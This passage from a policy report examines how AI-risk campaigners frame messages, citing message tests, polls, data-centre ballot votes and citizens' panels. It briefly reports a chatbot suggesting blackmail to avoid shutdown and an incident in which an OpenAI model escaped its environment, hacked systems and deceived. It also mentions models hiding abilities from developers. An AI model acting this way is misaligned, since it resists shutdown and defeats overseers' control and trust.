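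Leicht therefore wants campaigners to handle job losses separately from AI safety. Compensating people who lose their jobs to AI would cost so much that only strong public demand could get it through Congress, so campaigners should prepare good proposals and wait for that demand. Safety rules for the most advanced models and international treaties need careful drafting, so he would keep them away from voters for as long as possible. Political donors on both sides could help by encouraging candidates to talk about other issues.

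He admits that this delays the public's say and that the objection troubles him. He answers that elected representatives deserve a chance to work on the problem until the next presidential election, when voters can judge the results. Voters can do that only if candidates offer them a choice on AI, and in July half of Americans agreed with neither party on the issue. Representatives would also have to use the time well. When the House voted on the ban on state AI laws, the lack of public attention did not make it careful, since at least one member said she had voted for the ban without knowing it was in the budget bill.

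Politicians also have less and less reason to stay quiet. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Are Riding the AI Wave to Stardom* describes members of both parties who are building careers on AI. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has introduced bills on children's chatbots and pricing by algorithm, and he calls the issue a "huge opportunity" for his party to side with ordinary people. Obernolte, the House Republicans' main expert on AI, became his conference's policy chair this year. In the autumn elections, candidates and outside groups also spent heavily on advertisements about data centres. Donors who wanted these people to drop the subject would be asking them to give up a political advantage.

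Even so, Leicht may be partly right about the technical issues. Campaign advertisements in 2026 rarely mentioned losing control of AI, and hardly any voters named AI as their top issue. A senator could probably still negotiate the details of an audit rule without many constituents noticing. But neither side controls how long public attention will stay this low. Coxon got senators' attention in September without a movement or super PAC, and any other researcher at an AI company could resign and do the same.

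## Should the debate start from extinction or from harms people already feel?

Many people in AI safety joined the cause because they fear extinction, so they tend to start with it when they make their case to the public. A test by the Seismic Foundation suggests this is a mistake with a general audience, though the test has weaknesses. There is also a serious case for stating the worst risk plainly.

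### Seismic's message test

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They drew respondents from five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

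They used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four of the messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling.

Suppose the four warnings are that AI could take your job, that a chatbot could harm your child, that terrorists could use AI to make a weapon, and that AI could wipe out humanity. (These are illustrations, not Seismic's wording.) A respondent picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. Those two choices reveal her ranking for five of the six possible pairs, because she puts jobs above the other three and puts both children and weapons above extinction. A later round may show how she ranks children against weapons.

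Each person saw 60 messages over 15 rounds, so each of the 18 messages appeared about three times per person and roughly 3,500 times across the sample. A message scores above zero if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least compelling. MaxDiff forces people to choose between messages, which prevents them from rating nearly everything highly, as they often do when they rate messages one at a time.

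Jobs ranked first and children second. The three messages about children also had the most consistent scores, which suggests that the subject is compelling however it is worded. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest score of all. It ranked last or second-last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

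MaxDiff measures only how messages compare with one another. Even if all 18 messages would have persuaded someone to sign a petition, one would still have come last. Trippenbach and colleagues go too far when they conclude that extinction messages are "ineffective" with the public, since the test shows only that other messages did better.

Averages can also hide a committed minority. If one person in ten found an extinction message alarming enough to spend her weekends campaigning, and the other nine found it far-fetched, the message would score very badly on average. It might still recruit more volunteers than a message about jobs that all ten mildly approved of. A campaign that needs a few thousand activists, rather than millions of sympathetic voters, should therefore care more about the minority than the average.

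Respondents also only had to say which message would make them act, and people are poor judges of that. Seismic's focus groups seldom connected the threat to their jobs with politics, so the winning theme may produce less action than respondents predicted.

The researchers have an interest in the subject too. Two of the four work at Seismic, one at Blue State, a campaign agency, and one at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious motive to make it look like a bad place to start, but their paper recommends a strategy that organisations like theirs would carry out.

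Social Change Lab used a stronger design in Britain and also found extinction in last place. Its preregistered, randomised trial, reported in March 2026, measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about harms from AI. On an index that set environmental harm at 100, extinction scored 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end. The group had also hoped to run the experiment in the United States, according to its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

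But jobs, which did best in Seismic's study, scored only 58 in the British trial, and harm to relationships scored 38. Seismic did not test an environmental message. According to the studies, extinction is a poor opening for a general audience, but their results conflict on what to say instead. Environmental harm is the subject on which American Democrats and Republicans differ most, so a message that did well in Britain could divide Americans along party lines.

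### Why did extinction come last?

Trippenbach and colleagues give the same three reasons here as they do for AI's low ranking among issues: people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

The argument about death relies on terror management theory, the idea that people reminded of their own death protect themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and culture. In a 1994 experiment, Americans who had reflected on their death more strongly preferred the writer of a pro-American essay to the writer of an anti-American one.

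*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) reports an attempt to repeat that experiment in 21 American laboratories with more than 2,200 participants. Half the laboratories followed a procedure that specialists in the theory had helped design, and the other half devised their own from the published article. Neither group found the effect. The average effect across laboratories was 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17, so the true effect could be zero and is unlikely to be large. One of the original researchers had warned against running the study between September 2016 and May 2017, around Donald Trump's first election. Klein and colleagues accept that the effect may exist in some political climates, but they think the field now needs a convincing demonstration of it.

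Part of the theory has held up better. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, asked people in 11 countries to write about either their own death or dental pain and then to complete words with missing letters, such as "COFF_ _", which could become "coffin" or "coffee". Those who had written about death produced more death-related words. So a reminder of death makes people think about death, but this doesn't show that they then reject the message that reminded them.

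Seismic's own results also count against the explanation that thoughts of death put people off. Its focus groups associated AI's danger to children with Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. If the explanation were right, the messages about children and weapons of mass destruction should have done badly, but both did better than the messages about extinction.

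In other settings people seem quite willing to hear about deadly AI. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (*Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*) that one of his videos did poorly at first. It covered an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might use blackmail to avoid being shut down. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", and the video reached 10 million views, although clicking on a video takes little commitment. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a small pilot in which people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% said afterwards that they were more concerned.

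Exponential growth is hard to picture, and people who imagine steady progress instead will probably find talk of machines overpowering humanity absurd. Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. After five years, it could complete tasks that take 1,024 hours, about half a working year. Someone who expected it to gain an hour every six months would have predicted 11 hours.

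Misjudging growth is a common mistake, even among educated people who know about it, and it may make extinction harder to believe. But it can't explain why messages about jobs came first and did so much better than messages about extinction, because mass unemployment caused by AI also depends on rapid progress. Most Americans are at least aware that AI is moving quickly, since most said in AP-NORC's September 2026 poll that it was developing too fast.

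The argument about personal connection fits the results best, since most adults have had a job and most know a child. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports an experiment in which 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those with an identifiable victim raised it more than those that relied on statistics. In a statistical analysis, how vivid people found the stories accounted for the difference. The victims were strangers, though, so readers did not need a personal connection to become concerned. If vividness is what matters, a well-told story about losing control of AI could do better than the messages Seismic tested.

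A simpler explanation is that people doubted extinction would happen. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, asked people to judge outcomes of AI. Participants rated existential risks as less likely than immediate harms and thought AI was less capable of causing them, but expected the impact of both to be about as large if they occurred. Someone with those views might well choose the message about jobs, even if thinking about death doesn't bother her.

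If doubt is the obstacle, a real incident should reduce it, and focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that one did. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. By August, details had emerged of an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An OpenAI model had escaped its closed environment, hacked other systems and engaged in deception. When the researchers replaced the executives' warnings with this story, future dangers that listeners had treated as conjecture seemed plausible to conservatives as well.

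Most participants had not heard of the incident. The groups were small, and other wording changed between the rounds, so the story may not fully explain the difference. Still, Seismic ran its test nine months before these groups met, when campaigners had no comparable event to cite. Nobody seems to have repeated that test since, and existential risk might score better now.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

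Some critics object to talk of extinction even if it works, because they think it takes attention away from people AI is already harming and that this suits the companies responsible. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told readers to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and replies that the worse a possible disaster is, the more unlikely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to discuss extinction, but doing so could still take attention away from present harms.

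Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about extinction distract ordinary readers from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same for every topic.

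Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing it, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. If talk of extinction is a distraction, the same readers should have become less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The table shows how their ratings of those harms differed from the control group's.

| Experiment | Question about immediate harms | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
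|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Is AI capable of causing them? | 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| June | Is AI capable of causing them? | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| June | Is AI capable of causing them? | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| May | How likely are they within ten years? | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| June | How likely are they within ten years? | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| May | How large would the impact be? | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
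| June | How large would the impact be? | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none were true, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance, and the adjusted P values allow for this. Only the increase in February is clearly significant. The only result that supports the critics is a 0.42-point fall in May in how serious people thought immediate harms would be. It narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger June sample. Hoes and Gilardi concluded that there was no consistent evidence of distraction. Six of the seven effects went in the opposite direction, though most were too small to distinguish from chance.

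These experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, and a reader can rate one danger higher without rating another lower. But a newspaper has limited space on its front page, and a senator may have only one adviser who understands AI. If that adviser spends the month on rogue AI, nobody in the office works on biased hiring software, even if the senator is worried about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

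Some examples suggest that warnings about extinction crowd out present harms in policymaking, but they are hard to interpret. Critics of Britain's 2023 summit said people whom an algorithm had fired or profiled were absent because the event focused on remote risks. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI & Digital Policy, a group concerned with fairness and accountability, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money going to the opposing AI camps had polarised the field and weakened policy just when civil rights needed more attention. But during the same years the Take It Down Act became law, and states passed rules on chatbots and hiring. To settle the question, someone would have to count hearings, grants and enforcement cases before and after 2023, and estimate what would have happened without the extinction warnings.

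It would be difficult to estimate how much talk of extinction distracts from present harms, because ChatGPT changed so much at once. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the claim that such talk creates hype and investment, which then draw attention away from those harms. It suggests that ChatGPT more likely led to the investment, which then led to fears about where AI was heading. It accepts that executives who resist regulation while recommending self-regulation could distract from current harms. In that case, the problem would be their lobbying, whichever risk they talked about.

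The two camps would still disagree if nobody were distracted. People who work on present harms see unfair dismissals and biased policing as the problem itself, not as a way to interest the public in something else. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* that AI has to resonate as an issue "affecting people's material lives". Seismic's advice sounds almost the same, but it hopes that people who start with these concerns will eventually support rules against catastrophe. The camps can still cooperate. PauseAI UK says it and Pull the Plug, which campaigns on existing harms, brought equal numbers of people to the February 2026 march in London.

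### The case for naming the worst risk

One argument for speaking plainly about extinction is honesty. A campaigner who fears extinction but talks only about jobs, because that message tested better, is holding back her main reason. Parents and union members who joined her may feel used when they find out, and opponents can quote her private writing against her. The risk is greatest for groups already known for their views on extinction. In early 2026 the Future of Life Institute ran advertisements it called "pro-human", and The National (2026) quotes its promise of progress that does not come at the expense of dignity, communities or families. This is not dishonest if the institute cares about families too, but a viewer would not learn from that promise that it also wants to ban superintelligence.

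The other argument is that a campaign about one harm may produce a law that addresses only that harm. Trippenbach and colleagues, however, hope for what they call spillover. A chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide might lead legislators to introduce safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could later help with catastrophic risks. Britain's Online Safety Act offers some support for this hope. The campaign after the schoolgirl Molly Russell's death began with harmful posts on Instagram and ended with a regulator for platforms in general.

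Spillover can also fail, as Trippenbach and colleagues admit. Legislators may stop at age limits or parental controls, and the public may then feel that AI has been dealt with. After several lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, the chatbot company Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations. This may protect them, but it doesn't affect whether anyone could switch off a much more capable system. Some parts of a law carry over more easily than others. A regulator that can inspect a model and delay its release could use those powers against any danger, but a test for whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would not reveal whether a model hides its abilities from its developers.

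Campaigners may be able to ask openly for rules against loss of control, and win public support, without first persuading people that extinction is likely. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 86% of likely voters, including 83% of Republicans, wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 84% said Congress should make sure someone addresses the risk of losing control. Respondents did not have to consider the drawbacks of an off switch. Engagious also found that people supported its six proposed policies, including an off switch and government testing, whether or not they worried about future catastrophe.

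ControlAI (2026), a British non-profit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, goes further and tells politicians about extinction "without mincing words". It argues that countries will not make the major sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence unless their leaders understand the danger. By January 2026 more than 110 British lawmakers had supported its campaign, including about half of those it had briefed. An assessment for donors, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, counts 125 supporters from several parties after sixteen months of work by roughly three full-time advisers. These supporters signed a statement that recognises the risk of extinction and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

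This is impressive for such a small team, and it shows that talking about extinction does not put off every audience. But politicians who agree to a briefing are more open-minded than average, and they get half an hour of explanation, while Seismic's respondents got a sentence. Signing a statement also takes little effort or political risk. The 125 are fewer than a tenth of the members of both houses of Parliament, and Britain still has no law of the kind they called for. The results are compatible with Seismic's, since a message can work on legislators in private meetings and fail with voters who see it between two videos.

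### Paying creators to reach a wider audience

ControlAI also takes the extinction message to the public, largely through people who already have an audience. The videos on its own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator received 1.6 million. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, a popular science programme, which received 1.8 million. By January 2026 the group had made 14 videos with creators who had more than 20 million subscribers between them.

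The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects of this kind, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley, California, supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their output to deal with AI's effects on society. One of them, Janet Oganah, told the newspaper that being in San Francisco "makes you realize who is not in the room". She mostly covers AI through work and jobs, and about 70% of her audience are women.

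Creators reach people who would never read an open letter, but it is less clear what viewers do next. ControlAI reports that more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States used its website to send their representatives over 160,000 messages. Its American page later gives a count of over 195,000 messages. Even if all 30,000 people had come from the two videos with the most reported views, fewer than one view in a hundred would have led someone to write. Still, that is a hundred times as many people as marched in London, and they may be the committed minority that does not show up in an average score.

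Hank Green, the SciShow host, took ControlAI's money for an episode but told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it "silly" to believe AI would kill everyone. His independence probably makes viewers trust him more. But the AI industry also pays creators, and viewers who learn that both sides do so may start to discount all sponsored videos about AI. The word "murder" in Spartz's new title did come from a detail in the research paper, but a field that depends on scientific credibility can lose it by picking the most frightening detail every time.

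### Do fights over data centres lead to bigger questions?

Message tests measure what people say would move them, while local votes on data centres in November 2026 showed what got them to organise and turn out. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a count of 41 measures in 10 states on 3 November, and voters sided with restricting data centres in 40 of them.

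Voters passed 27 measures that limited data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). In the other 13 contests, voters opposed data centres by voting no. Some Illinois towns, for example, voted against supporting development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for extra review of certain developments.

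Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five other towns, including Piqua and Urbana, approved outright bans. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction. Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the 40 victories make opinion elsewhere look more one-sided than it is. But the Ohio poll, like Quinnipiac's national one, suggests that most other places would have voted the same way.

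Voters told reporters about water, electricity, noise and land, and none of these votes was about extinction. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) links the results to anger about bills and pollution, and to years of work by Black environmental organisers. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds concern about local control and the rapid growth of AI. Seismic recommends starting with harms like these, which also fit the British trial in which environmental harm came top.

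People who have studied the backlash against data centres disagree about whether it concerns AI. TechSpot's *Data center backlash isn't about AI, it's about who pays the bills* (2026) reports a review of polls by the researcher Andy Masley, who concluded that distrust of technology companies and doubts about AI were not enough to explain the backlash. Garimella (2026), in *Some thoughts on the AI data center backlash*, points out that roughly 70% of each party's supporters oppose data centres whether or not they live near one, and those who live far away can't be bothered by the noise. He also argues that data centres did not raise electricity bills through 2024, and lowered them in some places.

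Neither point proves that people are objecting to AI itself. A household far from any data centre can still blame data centres for its power bill, rightly or wrongly, and Garimella's figures stop before the price rises of 2025. But he also thinks many people see no benefit from what data centres do. He quotes Abdul El-Sayed, a candidate for Congress in Michigan, who complained that the power and water would go to someone asking ChatGPT "meaningless questions". His complaint is about AI's value as well as the resources it uses, but it is very different from a fear of losing control of AI. In fact, someone who thinks AI is trivial has little reason to think it could overpower humanity.

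Companies' responses could help separate these motives. If a developer paid for its own power supply, recycled its water and silenced its fans, people who cared only about bills and noise would probably drop their opposition, while people who distrusted the company or disliked AI would probably not. Garimella says residents now see larger incentives from developers as a warning sign, which suggests that distrust has become part of the dispute.

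Some organisers are trying to connect the local dispute to a wider one about AI. *The newest bipartisan issue* (Weisberger, 2026) describes a protest in Hernando County, Florida, where the county had approved a one-year moratorium but a residents' group wanted a permanent ban. The protest was one of 142 in a campaign by Humans First, which also campaigns on AI more broadly. *The data center backlash is reshaping American politics* (Neuman, 2026) found that such disputes cut across party lines and produced unexpected alliances. That gives organisers an audience that AI safety groups have rarely reached, including conservatives who would ignore a speech about superintelligence.

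In an experiment by Brodeur and co-authors, people who read negative messages about AI and the environment became more supportive of regulation and less supportive of subsidies for AI-enabled technology. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the message made little difference. This is some evidence that environmental concern can increase support for regulation, but the experiment concerned AI's energy use, and someone who wants a cap on electricity consumption may have no opinion about testing models for deception.

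The most direct test would be to survey residents before and after a data-centre dispute and compare them with people in similar towns that had none. If the disputes lead people to wider questions about AI, support for rules on the models themselves should rise more in the towns that had disputes. No such study appears to exist. Engagious's focus groups come closest, because they moved from data centres and other present problems to the Hugging Face incident and then to catastrophe, and listeners followed. But the groups were guided by a professional script, which residents at a zoning meeting don't have.

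In Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026), Aziz Huq argues that opponents of data centres should use state and local powers to build towards national regulation of AI, since federal action is blocked for now. A local ban isn't enough, because a company that loses a site in Piqua can build elsewhere and train the same model. For Huq's plan to work, people who have won the fight over their water and power bills would have to campaign again, this time for state legislation that may not mention data centres.

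## Can citizens' panels get round these barriers, and does anyone act on them?

Fights over data centres attract people who already have a grievance. Citizens' panels, whose members are chosen by lot, are meant to involve everyone else as well. Several panels on AI since 2023 have reached sensible conclusions, but governments and companies have seldom acted on them in any identifiable way.

### How a panel works

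Belgium ran one of the most thorough panels on AI in 2024, while it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union. According to the presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024), the organisers invited 16,200 people picked by lot. Half of the invitations went to socially and economically disadvantaged people, who are less likely to accept. About 7% of those invited (1,170 people) volunteered. The organisers selected 60 of them who roughly matched the population in language, region, sex and origin, with extra places for young people. They paid each member €320, arranged childcare and offered hotel rooms to those who lived far away.

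This second selection can correct for age or region, but not for willingness to spend three weekends talking about AI. The panel also had more members who had been through higher education than the organisers intended (47%, against a target of 41%).

On the first weekend, members tried out 15 uses of AI, in fields from health to defence, and questioned experts. On the second, they discussed specific topics in small groups, which the organisers reshuffled to mix the members. On the third, experts criticised the draft, and the panel then voted on each of nine messages to Belgian and European leaders. Nearly everyone supported all nine, and only three people dropped out.

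A deliberative poll is a larger variant developed by Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. Participants answer the same survey before and after deliberating, instead of writing joint recommendations. A control group answers both surveys without deliberating, which helps to separate the effect of the discussion from the effect of the news. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a poll that Meta commissioned in October 2023 on how chatbots should treat their users. Small groups met by video in meetings run by software, which managed the queue to speak, prompted people who had stayed silent and intervened when someone was rude. Each group also agreed on questions to put to a panel of experts with competing views.

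### Why a panel might weaken party cues and competing priorities

Most voters hear about an AI bill from politicians or news reports, and learn at the same time which party wants it. Panel members usually hear about the policy itself first, from several experts, and have time to ask questions. Party leaders are not in the room, and members can change their minds without risking defeat in a primary.

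Surveys that imitate part of this process suggest that it can produce agreement. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, found that majorities of both Democrats and Republicans supported 106 policies on 14 subjects, including AI. The programme had picked these policies because they had already won support from both parties in earlier surveys, so the total is weak evidence of how often the parties agree. But people in those earlier surveys had read a briefing and judged arguments for and against each policy before answering. Democrats and Republicans can therefore still agree after considering opposing arguments, at least in a survey. A panel that had to discuss policing or a new federal agency might still split along party lines, as state legislators did.

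Panels also give their members more reason to learn about AI. One vote among millions hardly affects an election, so a busy voter has little reason to spend a weekend studying AI. A member of a 60-person panel has real influence over what it writes, and doesn't have to choose between AI and petrol prices because AI is the only item on the agenda. A panel can show what people would think about AI if they had time for it, but AI remains a low priority for everyone else.

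Another argument for panels is that experts and the public see AI differently. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults and 425 master's students who had just taken a graduate course in AI. The students were more supportive than the public of using AI, but no more supportive of regulating it. The researchers, who ran the survey in 2021, warn that limiting the debate to those who know most could reduce the influence of the people who see the most risk. Panels include such people, but also teach them about AI, which may lead them to think more like the students.

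### When does political conversation reduce hostility?

Panels bring together supporters of different parties, which might make them less hostile to one another. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, tested when conversation has this effect, though with a chatbot in place of the other person. In September 2025 they asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to pick a political issue that mattered to them and explain their position. Each participant then exchanged up to four messages with a chatbot that was randomly assigned to play a Democrat or a Republican and to agree or disagree with them. Using a chatbot let the researchers vary party and opinion separately, which is hard with real people because supporters of the other party usually do disagree.

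Participants rated their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. Before the conversation, they felt on average 47.5 points warmer towards their own party than towards the other. The table shows how much that gap shrank, compared with the change among people whose chatbot shared both their party and their opinion.

| The chatbot played | Reduction in the gap | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent who agreed | 5.3 points | Warmer feelings towards the other party |
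| A fellow supporter who disagreed | 3.1 points | Cooler feelings towards their own party |
| An opponent who disagreed | 3.0 points | Warmer feelings towards the other party |

The last of these effects disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only people who had correctly recognised the chatbot's stance. The other two support their theory that conversation helps most when it breaks the expected link between party and opinion. Among Republicans, however, only talking to an opponent who agreed with them made a significant difference. Participants did not change their minds about the issues, and they enjoyed these conversations less than talking to someone who shared both their party and view.

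At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again, and the differences in warmth had disappeared. But people who had talked to a member of their own party who disagreed with them still thought the party was further from their own position.

If the theory holds for people as well as chatbots, AI is a promising subject for a panel. Equal shares of Democrats and Republicans want mandatory safety tests, for example, so members discussing tests would keep meeting political opponents who agreed with them. But nobody has yet run this experiment on a panel, and spending three weekends with strangers is very different from typing a few messages to a chatbot. Longer contact may have longer-lasting effects, or members may go home to their usual news and friends and drift back.

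### What panels on AI have concluded

The smallest of the panels below, the People's Panel on AI, had 11 members and met during the week of Britain's Bletchley Park summit in 2023. They attended the AI Fringe, a series of events held around the summit, and then gave their verdict. The largest project, Global Dialogues, is really a repeated international survey with open-ended questions. The Collective Intelligence Project, the non-profit that runs it, reports in *Global Dialogues Challenge* that it has gathered answers from thousands of people in more than 70 countries.

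The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a deliberative poll from November 2025 on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Six companies took part: Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal.

| Panel | Who took part | Time | Sponsor or organiser | Main conclusions | Change of opinion | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 people chosen by lot | About a week | Connected by Data, a non-profit | Give citizens a central role in governing AI; support workers as jobs change | Too few people to measure | Ministers had not promised to respond |
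| Meta's chatbot forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, from online polling panels | One weekend | Meta, with Stanford | Chatbots may seem human if users know what they are | Share who thought AI had a positive impact rose 4 to 9 points | Meta says its forums inform products and policies |
| Belgian panel, 2024 | 60 people chosen by lot | Three weekends | Belgian government | Nine messages, including that AI should help workers without replacing them | Trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 | Organisers presented the results to politicians and companies |
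| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | 503 people in the United States and India, from national samples | Online sessions | Stanford, with six companies | Use agents for low-risk tasks; require a user's approval for riskier ones | Stanford's announcement gives no figures | Companies welcomed the findings |
| Global Dialogues, continuing | Thousands of people, recruited online | Short online sessions | Collective Intelligence Project | Agents should ask permission, and people should step in after errors | Tracks views across rounds, not before and after discussion | Anyone can use the data |

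In 2025 the EPFL AI Center, at a Swiss technical university, and the University of Geneva held a citizens' assembly that took four full days. That October, Stanford held a deliberative poll on the proposals in Colorado's AI Act. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups for both. Seven months after the poll, Colorado's legislators replaced the act with a weaker one.

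Where organisers measured opinion before and after, participants became more favourable to AI. In Belgium, average worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8 out of 5, and agreement that it threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. In Meta's forum, the share of American participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The Belgian panel had only 60 members and no control group, and the Meta figures show changes among participants without comparing them with the control group. Still, opinion moved in the same direction in both, which should worry campaigners who assume that a better-informed public would be more alarmed.

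People can feel better about AI without overlooking its faults or wanting fewer rules. The share of Meta's American and Spanish participants who agreed that chatbots replicate biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. The Belgian panel came to trust AI more, but wrote that a few companies' control of the technology could endanger democracy.

### "GM Nation?"

In 2003 Britain held a far bigger public debate on a new technology, genetically modified (GM) crops. The government had to decide whether farmers could grow them commercially, and it paid for a national discussion called "GM Nation?", run by an independent board. Anyone could take part, so this was not a citizens' panel. Over about six weeks that summer there were some 675 public meetings, and roughly 37,000 people sent back questionnaires.

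The board expected people with strong views to turn up, so as a check it recruited 77 members of the public who had not been involved in the argument. It divided them into ten discussion groups, which each met twice, two weeks apart. Members researched the subject themselves between meetings.

More than half of those who returned questionnaires said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain. The 77 were much less decided at the start, and readier to see possible benefits in medicine or for poor countries. A separate national survey soon after the debate found that just over a third of Britons opposed GM food, 13% supported it and about four in ten neither supported nor opposed it. Opponents therefore did outnumber supporters nationally, as they had at the open meetings, but public opinion was much less settled than the meetings suggested.

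As the 77 learned more, they became more doubtful about GM crops, the opposite of what happened in Belgium with AI. The group was too small to prove much, but the contrast suggests that deliberation doesn't always move opinion in the same direction. What people learn probably affects how their views change. British shoppers in 2003 could see little benefit to themselves in a crop that tolerated weedkiller, whereas the Belgians began by trying out AI tools, some of them for medicine. Who chooses the speakers may also matter.

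In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that the government would neither ban GM crops generally nor give them general approval. She opposed growing the GM beet and oilseed rape that had harmed wildlife in farm trials, and approved one type of GM maize, subject to conditions. The decision followed the trials much more closely than the public debate, in which most people had wanted no GM crops, or at least none yet. Three weeks later Bayer, the company behind the maize, abandoned it because the conditions made it uneconomic. Opponents got most of what they wanted, but mainly for reasons that had little to do with the debate's 675 meetings.

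A similar open debate on AI would probably attract the people who already answer government consultations, such as artists angry about copyright, along with residents fighting data centres. Choosing participants by lot deals with that problem, but ministers could still promise to listen without saying what would count as listening, as they did with "GM Nation?".

### Can so few people speak for everyone?

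The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that citizens' panels require millions of people to defer blindly to a few others they did not choose. *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* (Petit and Oleart, 2026) quotes her remark that "[e]mpowering the few is hardly ever a way of empowering the many". Citizens cannot vote against a panel they dislike, as they can against a member of parliament.

One response is to make panels much bigger. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* investigates whether an automated moderator can produce the same effects as a face-to-face deliberative poll, since human moderators are expensive. It cites a 2004 proposal for a "Deliberation Day", on which a whole country would meet in small groups a few weeks before an election. Meta's forum shows some appetite for this. The organisers planned for 200 people in each country and got nearly twice as many. But only 9.4% of the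 people pollsters first interviewed took part, and a mass version would have to persuade the rest.

A more practical reply is to let the wider public judge the panel's work. In Ireland, 99 citizens chosen to reflect the population recommended loosening the constitutional ban on abortion. Parliament held its own inquiry and then a referendum in May 2018, and two-thirds of voters agreed. The assembly gave politicians the confidence to put a question they had avoided for years, but the decision stayed with voters, who could have rejected the change.

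### Who chooses the question?

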